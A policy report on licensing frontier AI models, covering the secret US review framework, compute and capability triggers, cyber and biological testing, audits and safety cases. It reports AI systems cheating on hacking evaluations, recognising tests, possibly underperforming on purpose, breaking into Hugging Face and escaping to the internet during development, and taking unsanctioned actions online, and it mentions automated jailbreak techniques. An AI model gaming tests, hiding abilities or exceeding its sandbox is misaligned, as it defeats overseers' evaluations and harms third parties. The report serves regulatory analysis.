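Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed the main unknowns as the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

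The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that tested Fable's safeguards before its release.

The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train a model to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it what the government fears most. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who decides and how long it takes.

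Keeping the document secret also favours the companies that have seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers had read it, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the document to be published.

### Rule or favour

Licensing is rule-based when applicants can read the criteria, expect a decision by a deadline, get written reasons and appeal. Without these conditions, approval is closer to a favour. The FAA's rules for rocket launches include published criteria and a deadline, but the 2026 decisions on AI releases meet few of the conditions.

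| | Fable and Mythos order | GPT-5.6 preview | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | Classified tests, unpublished procedure |
| Deadline | None, but lifted after 18 days | None announced, but cleared after 12 days | Up to 30 days of government access, with no stated duty to decide |
| Written reasons | Legal grounds, but no details of the danger | Only a general reference to security | Not known |
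| Appeal | A lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal against | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |

The lack of criteria did the most damage, because Anthropic couldn't have known in advance what would get Fable recalled. The company doubts that any developer can yet build a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed, so a standard of perfect resistance would stop all new releases. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, likewise argues that all software has flaws that need patching and that finding one isn't a national security crisis.

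After the order, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of bypasses. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The government could adopt something similar, though the companies it oversees would have written the first draft.

The administration acted quickly by the FAA's standards. But Anthropic spent much of June sending people to Washington to argue its case, and a start-up with one product and little cash might not have survived the wait. Appealing was also harder than usual, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review. Challengers must mostly argue that an order is unconstitutional or plainly beyond the department's powers.

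The department had a more open option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a temporary control based on them, so that every developer would know the threshold. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### The danger of favouritism

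It was easy to suspect that the June letter was part of a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still fighting over the label in court when the letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

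Other facts suggest that the government did not single out Anthropic. The administration restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, and it let Fable back on the market within three weeks. Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The administration gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI. Sacks says Anthropic had already refused to act voluntarily, which would explain the difference if true. Without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

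Conner is more worried about how officials could use the same power later. Before an election, they could give the Republican National Committee access to a new model as a trusted partner and deny it to the Democrats. A president could block one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested, or secretly demand political content as a condition of release. These are hypotheticals, and Conner presents no evidence that any has happened. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release would also have good reason to keep quiet if one of them did happen.

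Most of the critics want the government to have some power. Anthropic protested against the order but repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could override it. Just Security warns that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private orders to use.

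### A watchdog like FINRA, and the White House accord

One alternative to having officials decide is a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokers. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

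A body like FINRA for AI could publish criteria and hear appeals, both of which were missing in June, and could hire engineers at private-sector salaries. It would also keep individual decisions further from the White House. But FINRA's authority depends on the law that requires brokers to join. If membership were optional, an AI developer could leave as soon as the watchdog objected to a release.

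The administration chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, AP reported. The White House set some dates for it after a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The companies also agreed to announce controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

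These milestones concern how companies supervise themselves, and none requires the government's consent for a release. The companies would also hire their own auditors, the same weakness that Bullock sees in the Illinois law. If a company broke its promises and went ahead with a dangerous model, officials would probably have to resort to another export-control letter.

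## Deciding which AI systems need a licence, and when

Aviation law often depends on things anyone can weigh or count. American hobbyists, for example, have to register a drone only if it weighs at least 250 grams. Weight is a crude guide to danger, but it doesn't go out of date, because a 250-gram drone will hit someone just as hard in ten years. Frontier AI has no measurement like this, so the third premise of the aviation argument, that the law can define what needs a licence, is harder to satisfy.

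Lawmakers can base a licence requirement on the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or its developer's size or spending.

### Training compute

Most rules so far use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it.

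For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the approximate figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model of about this size.

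*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this trigger. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can calculate the figure easily and estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the computers can check it without learning any trade secrets. A high threshold also spares small companies, because computation on this scale is expensive. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about a year.

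But Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an "initial filter". A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. They don't think compute alone should determine the safeguards, since it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Their caution applies more strongly to licensing, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold would have to stop and wait for approval instead of just filling in a form.

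### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, by about fourfold a year on Heim and Koessler's figures. If the largest run today were also 10²⁶, the two trends would look like this:

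| Years from now | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁶ model | Operations in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

Within a year, a developer could therefore match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations without crossing a fixed threshold set at that level, and within three years without crossing the European one either. Meanwhile, rising budgets would push more models over both thresholds, including many nowhere near the frontier.

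Whether the licensing threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the licence is for. It should rise with the frontier if the aim is to watch the newest models, but fall if the aim is to stop anyone from releasing a model that can help an amateur make a virus, because such a model is no safer once better ones exist. Universities and start-ups would eventually need licences if the threshold kept falling. Heim and Koessler give efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold, but would raise it if experience showed that the models it covers pose little risk, or if falling costs brought in many small developers.

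The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ and 22 more that might have reached it. The first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections leave out unpublicised models and don't count separate versions built from the same training run, so a licensing authority might face many more. By comparison, the FAA received 17 new applications for launch licences in the first five years of Part 450.

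Outsiders often have to guess whether a model is above the compute threshold. When a developer does not publish enough information, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so with an error of average size, the true number could be below the European threshold. An authority could require the developer to disclose the true number, but it would still need a rule about which computation to count.

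The EU has been slow to change its threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

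### What training compute misses

The rule of thumb covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually adds about 1% to the total compute and many companies may do it to the same model. A recital in the EU's AI Act supports counting everything a developer does to enhance the model before deployment, including generating artificial training data.

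The choice has become more important since 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put post-training at 10 to 20% of total compute and expect its share to rise. Post-training can also add capability far out of proportion to its share of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

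Counting everything raises questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan think would be hard to answer in a statute. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, and legislators would have to decide whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all its later use might count as training. A company might also use a licensed model to invent a more efficient design, then build a small and powerful successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators could settle each point, but states might settle them differently, and companies could arrange their training to fit the rules.

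A model's abilities also depend on how much computation goes into each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it replies and generally does better when it has longer to think. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) raises the possibility, without measuring it, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations might require only 10²⁴ if the model reasoned for longer or tried many answers. None of the three schemes Ansari surveyed (American, European and British) takes account of the computation used to produce answers. Longer reasoning costs the user more money for each answer, which discourages casual misuse, but an attacker may need only one good answer.

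A capable model can also stay below the threshold if it is a small model trained on a larger model's answers, or if it reuses parts of existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Fine-tuning also raises Carpenter and Ezell's question of when a licensed model becomes a new one. Epoch AI describes European discussions in which a fine-tuned model would count as a separate model only if the changes significantly altered its risk. This can be hard to check. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research group AIAL, found that OpenAI had published the training-data summary required by EU law for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, one summary might be enough,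 but outsiders can't tell whether it did. An aircraft manufacturer that amends a type certificate can list the parts it changed, but fine-tuning can alter numbers throughout a model, and a list of them would not show which abilities had changed.

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first screen, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recognises their strengths but advises against using them alone. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Even when a threshold is used only as a screen, nobody has to examine a dangerous model that falls below it.

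### Measured capability

A capability trigger would require permission for any model that can perform a specified dangerous task, such as giving an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen. It would keep covering the same capabilities as training became more efficient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger security and tighter deployment controls.

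Some definitions compare a model with its rivals instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition would keep up with the technology without anyone having to revise a threshold. But if licensing relied on it, a model would no longer need a licence once competitors were more than a year ahead, even if it was still just as useful to criminals.

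The main difficulty is that nobody can measure a capability before the model exists. Every developer would have to test its models to learn whether it needed a licence, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could remove some of that incentive by making tests compulsory above a compute threshold. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) discusses such ways of combining compute with test results. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the trigger and would use capability tests to set the threshold.

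Under Executive Order 14409, classified tests of a model's abilities determine whether it needs a review, and developers can't read those tests. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long used published limits, such as key length, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review. She thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will need a review. A published list would help but could not guarantee this, since models sometimes have abilities their developers didn't expect.

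Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which a manufacturer can build into many kinds of aircraft. The FAA certifies engines separately from aircraft. But an engine maker knows fairly well the conditions an engine will face in an aircraft, while a customer can connect a model to software and tools that the model's developer never tested.

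### The developer's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law often regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the company can make a safe product dangerous.

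This trigger brings all of a large developer's models under supervision, including small ones like o1-mini. It also covers dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. It largely avoids the question of what counts as a new model, because a covered company would regularly report the capabilities it had found, and would also report any decision likely to add a lot of capability, whether or not it called the result a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say whether the company should need a licence. They present their trigger as compatible with anything from simple disclosure to the intensive supervision applied to a nuclear power plant.

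A company might try to avoid needing a licence by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be easy to spot.

Small developers are a bigger problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. A rule based on company size might miss such a model. Spending thresholds also go out of date. With the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer could repeat a $1 billion training run for about $37 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier,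 and that they have no very good answer to this. They recommend investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

Lawmakers can combine the triggers in different ways. If a company needs a licence only when it has both a large budget and a large model, as with the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, the rule will cover few developers and miss more dangers. If either condition is enough, the authority can supervise every model at the big companies and any very large model elsewhere. A small developer with a small but dangerous model would still escape supervision, unless someone happened to test the model. Premise 3 therefore holds reasonably well for today's frontier companies but poorly for those that will be able to copy them in a few years.

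### When permission should be needed

The later an authority decides, the better its evidence, but the less it can prevent. Just before release, it can examine a finished model, much as the FAA examines an airliner's design. The European Commission can now evaluate models at this stage, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A review before release needs a time limit. De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the American framework's 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they end. She would set a maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless officials cited a specific legal power to hold it back and gave their reasons in writing. This would prevent endless delay. But an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline, as it could under OpenAI's blueprint.

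Even a perfect review at release would miss harm that happens earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, when the agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the break-in came shortly before the Commission gained its power to demand access to frontier models. A licence required only for release would not have covered the test, even though it harmed a third party.

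*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar incident during development in September, when an internal OpenAI model exploited a network configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

These incidents are a problem for any licensing scheme that relies on tests of dangerous abilities, because the tests can themselves be dangerous. Aviation regulators deal with this by requiring permission before testing as well as after it. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can fly a prototype, and must make the test flights over open water or thinly populated areas. The equivalent for AI would be to require a developer to get its test environment approved before giving a powerful model hacking tasks. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation,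 thinks concrete security rules for training make sense and considers them the least controversial of the proposals he reviewed.

Developers also use new models internally before selling them, for example to write software or help build the next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using one to trade on financial markets, which could harm outsiders who had never heard of the model. Ansari cites research finding that the EU's AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how developers should comply.

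Lorica discusses a proposal to make developers evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. He finds it fairly practical but asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that the developer's own judgement would be enough. Another proposal would require three to nine months of public use before a model could help with internal research. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a developer's research tools. This requirement would also expose the public to the model first. The start of internal use is also harder to identify than the start of a release, because engineers can try out unfinished versions during training.

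The earliest point at which a licence could be required is before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept government oversight should be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. This is the only stage at which refusing a licence would prevent the model from being stolen, because it would not yet exist. But the authority would know only the planned compute, the developer's security and its record, so it would have to base any refusal on a guess about what the model might do.

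*The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of computers and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a training run across many small clusters, each legal on its own. The second condition gradually becomes harder to meet as efficiency improves.

The point at which a licence is required also limits what can trigger it. An authority can know a developer's budget and planned compute before training, so it can use them to decide who needs permission to begin. It can use measured capability only later, for decisions about internal use and release. A scheme could therefore license the developer first, based on its security, and then require tests at set points during training and before each wider use. Those points would be hard to choose, because a model can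 gain a dangerous ability between two tests, and every extra test delays a training run that already takes months.

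## Testing an AI model against a standard

Before licensing an AI model, an authority would need to be able to tell whether it was too dangerous. Examiners can now measure what a model can do, try to get past its safeguards, audit its developer's practices, and assess the developer's written argument that the model is safe. Premise 4 of the aviation argument, that someone can test for the danger beforehand, depends on what these methods can establish and whether there is a standard to compare the results with.

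### What capability tests can establish

Tests of hacking ability are the most developed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets tasks in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

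Because a real attack combines many skills, AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A licence based on the first results would have been out of date within weeks.

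A model that completes a cyber range can attack a small, weakly defended network once somebody has given it access. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

Failure on a range is even harder to interpret. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 25%, because ten are too few to rule that out with 95% confidence. The result also depends on how much computation the examiner pays for. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might succeed with a model that failed the examiner's test.

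The strongest models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. AISI estimates how long its simpler hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued for two years, the length would grow from one hour to 34 hours, and a test that took a regulator two years to write would probably be far too easy by the time it was finished. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

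A test that is too easy still has some use for licensing, because a model that completes it has clearly shown the ability, but such a test can't distinguish dangerous models from very dangerous ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have used this similarity to question the alarm about Mythos. An authority with a pass mark on these tasks would have had to refuse both models or neither.

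Biological danger is harder to test, because no responsible examiner would let a model help make a real pathogen as a test. Examiners can ask a model expert questions, but good answers don't show that an amateur could use them in a laboratory. In a better test, one group of amateurs uses the model, another uses only the internet, and both attempt the same harmless laboratory work. Such trials need many people. If 5% succeeded without the model and 10% with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 50 in each group would probably miss it.

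### Models that recognise or cheat on the test

Unlike an aircraft wing in a test rig, an AI agent may work out where it is. AISI (2026) put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took some measures to hide whose environment it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

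A model that recognises it is being tested could hide an ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence that any had done so unprompted. This lack of evidence is reassuring only if examiners would notice a model underperforming on purpose.

Models also cheat to raise their scores. AISI looked for prohibited shortcuts in its hacking tests and found them in all five models it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's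 *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model can appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. For a licensing authority, that mistake is less harmful than overlooking a hidden ability, since it delays a safe model instead of releasing a dangerous one. Breaking the examiner's explicit rules is also evidence of how a model might treat other people's rules.

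The tests can harm outsiders even when a government runs them. AISI says it wanted to find out what a capable attacker could get models to do, so in July 2026 it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts over four days. The targets were real people and organisations, but the actions failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. A rule that requires approval for dangerous test environments should therefore cover the examiner as well as the developer.

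### Safeguards, company practices and safety cases

To test safeguards, examiners try to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. If they fail, that shows only that they could not do it in the time they had. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, unless the developer notices and closes the account. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests. AISI reported that the technique worked against the best-defended systems.

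Open-weight models need safeguards that still work after users change the model. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it worked without removing too many other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

Auditors examine the company, including who approves a release and how well the company guards its model files. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, explains why examiners need both audits and model tests. A test may show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an audit may show that the company never ran the test. The blueprint also separates compliance (whether a company follows its own safety framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). A company with a weak framework can still pass a compliance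 audit.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot seriously help an amateur make a virus because the model lacks the knowledge or because filters block the relevant answers. The developer would have to support each step with test results. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview could complete both of AISI's ranges and GPT-5.5 could complete The Last Ones, so this argument is very hard to sustain for either model. Their developers would have to rely mainly on safeguards such as filters, and the safety case would be no stronger than those safeguards.

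The main advantage of a safety case is that it puts the developer's assumptions on paper, where a reviewer can challenge them. For example, a reviewer could have singled out Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly counter a misfiring MCAS. But a reviewer can't easily see what the developer has left out, and two reviewers may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### Why AI has no expected-casualty limit

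For a rocket launch, the FAA has a number to compare with the evidence, the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties. AI has no agreed equivalent. A calculation for one danger, an attack by someone using the model, might look like this:

expected extra deaths per year = *N* × *b* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *D*

*N* is the number of people per year who seriously try to use the model for an attack, and *b* is the chance that one of them gets past its safeguards. *p₁* and *p₀* are the chances that the attack succeeds with and without the model's help, and *D* is the average number of deaths from a successful attack.

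The figures below are invented, to show how uncertainty builds up.

| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year (*N*) | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of getting past safeguards (*b*) | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Added chance of success (*p₁* − *p₀*) | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds (*D*) | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected extra deaths per year | 0.8 | 100 | 8,100 |

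Each low or high guess differs from the middle one by a factor of about three, but the highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. Safeguard tests help estimate *b*, and trials with amateurs help estimate *p₁* − *p₀*. No test of the model can measure how many people want to start an epidemic or how many would die in one. Rocket engineers also have to estimate a new rocket's chance of failure, but they can look up how many people live under its path.

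Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by stating how large the harm must be but not how likely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A one-in-a-hundred chance would presumably be material, but it is unclear from the definition whether one in a million would be. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes licensing frontier models and limiting the review at first to "material" risks that can be "clearly articulated and measured". It gives no probability threshold either, and loss of control, one of its three risks, has no agreed measure.

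A risk tolerance would supply the missing probability. A government might, for example, accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model causes a disaster killing more than 1,000 people. Nobody could check from experience whether a model met that limit, since 95% confidence would require about 30,000 years without a disaster. A tolerance can still make the decision more disciplined. METR (2025) describes a safety framework that compares estimated risks with set tiers, adds a safety margin that depends on the uncertainty, and allows a release only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The procedure is sensible, but its result depends on who decides what is acceptable.

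Hazard levels tie safeguards to what a model can do, which removes the need to estimate probabilities. If a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, its developer must strengthen its security, however few people want such a weapon. The FAA similarly requires rockets to have an abort system when a failure would be too harmful, even if it is unlikely. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all those that METR first studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves and can move them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

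ARI therefore wants the government to set minimum standards for each company's framework in five areas: biological and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The framework would have to state how the company tests for each danger, why those tests are sufficient, and what result would require action. The regulator would revise the standards regularly, and could relax technical requirements but never lower the safety margin. However, the plan leaves the government to find a common measure of risk, and without one the regulator would struggle to show that a new rule was as safe as the old one.

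A standard could also measure how much a model adds to the dangers that already exist. A long series of models could then pass, each adding only a little to the last. The Illinois law partly prevents this. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, but doesn't count other general-purpose models as "elsewhere". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

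### Who should examine the models

Developers' own staff know their models best and can test them throughout training. But they depend on the company for their pay, like the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. An outside examiner could let the staff run most of the tests, then repeat a sample of them itself, but it would need enough expertise to choose the right sample.

A government agency has no customers to please. It can also use classified information about threats, an advantage that AISI cited in 2024. Khan, in her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks that with only about five frontier companies, government examiners could be faster and more independent than a private industry that would first have to be created. But the examiners would still need a method, and Khan points out that even hacking and biological ability lack agreed tests. AISI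 (2026) reports that an international network of public institutes completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026. A government may also keep its criteria secret, as in the American framework of 2026.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" as an alternative. The government would set the outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed. This could bring in expertise that civil-service salaries can't attract.

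The plan works best when the government can see the outcome. If it licensed regulators for self-driving cars, it could count crashes and drop a regulator whose clients had too many. If it licensed regulators to prevent engineered epidemics, it might learn that one was careless only after the first epidemic. Until then, the regulators would compete mainly on price and convenience, and a strict regulator could lose clients to a lenient one.

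An early draft of California's bill SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models for three years at a time. In court, a judge would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature dropped this scheme. The law it passed in 2026 requires a state agency to take steps by 2028 towards selecting and overseeing "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary.

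### What the state audit laws require

Illinois was the first state to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2027, a developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must in effect register, by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, before it develops or operates the model in the state. From January 2028, it must also hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators had postponed the law's effective date from 2027, according to a report by local radio station Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

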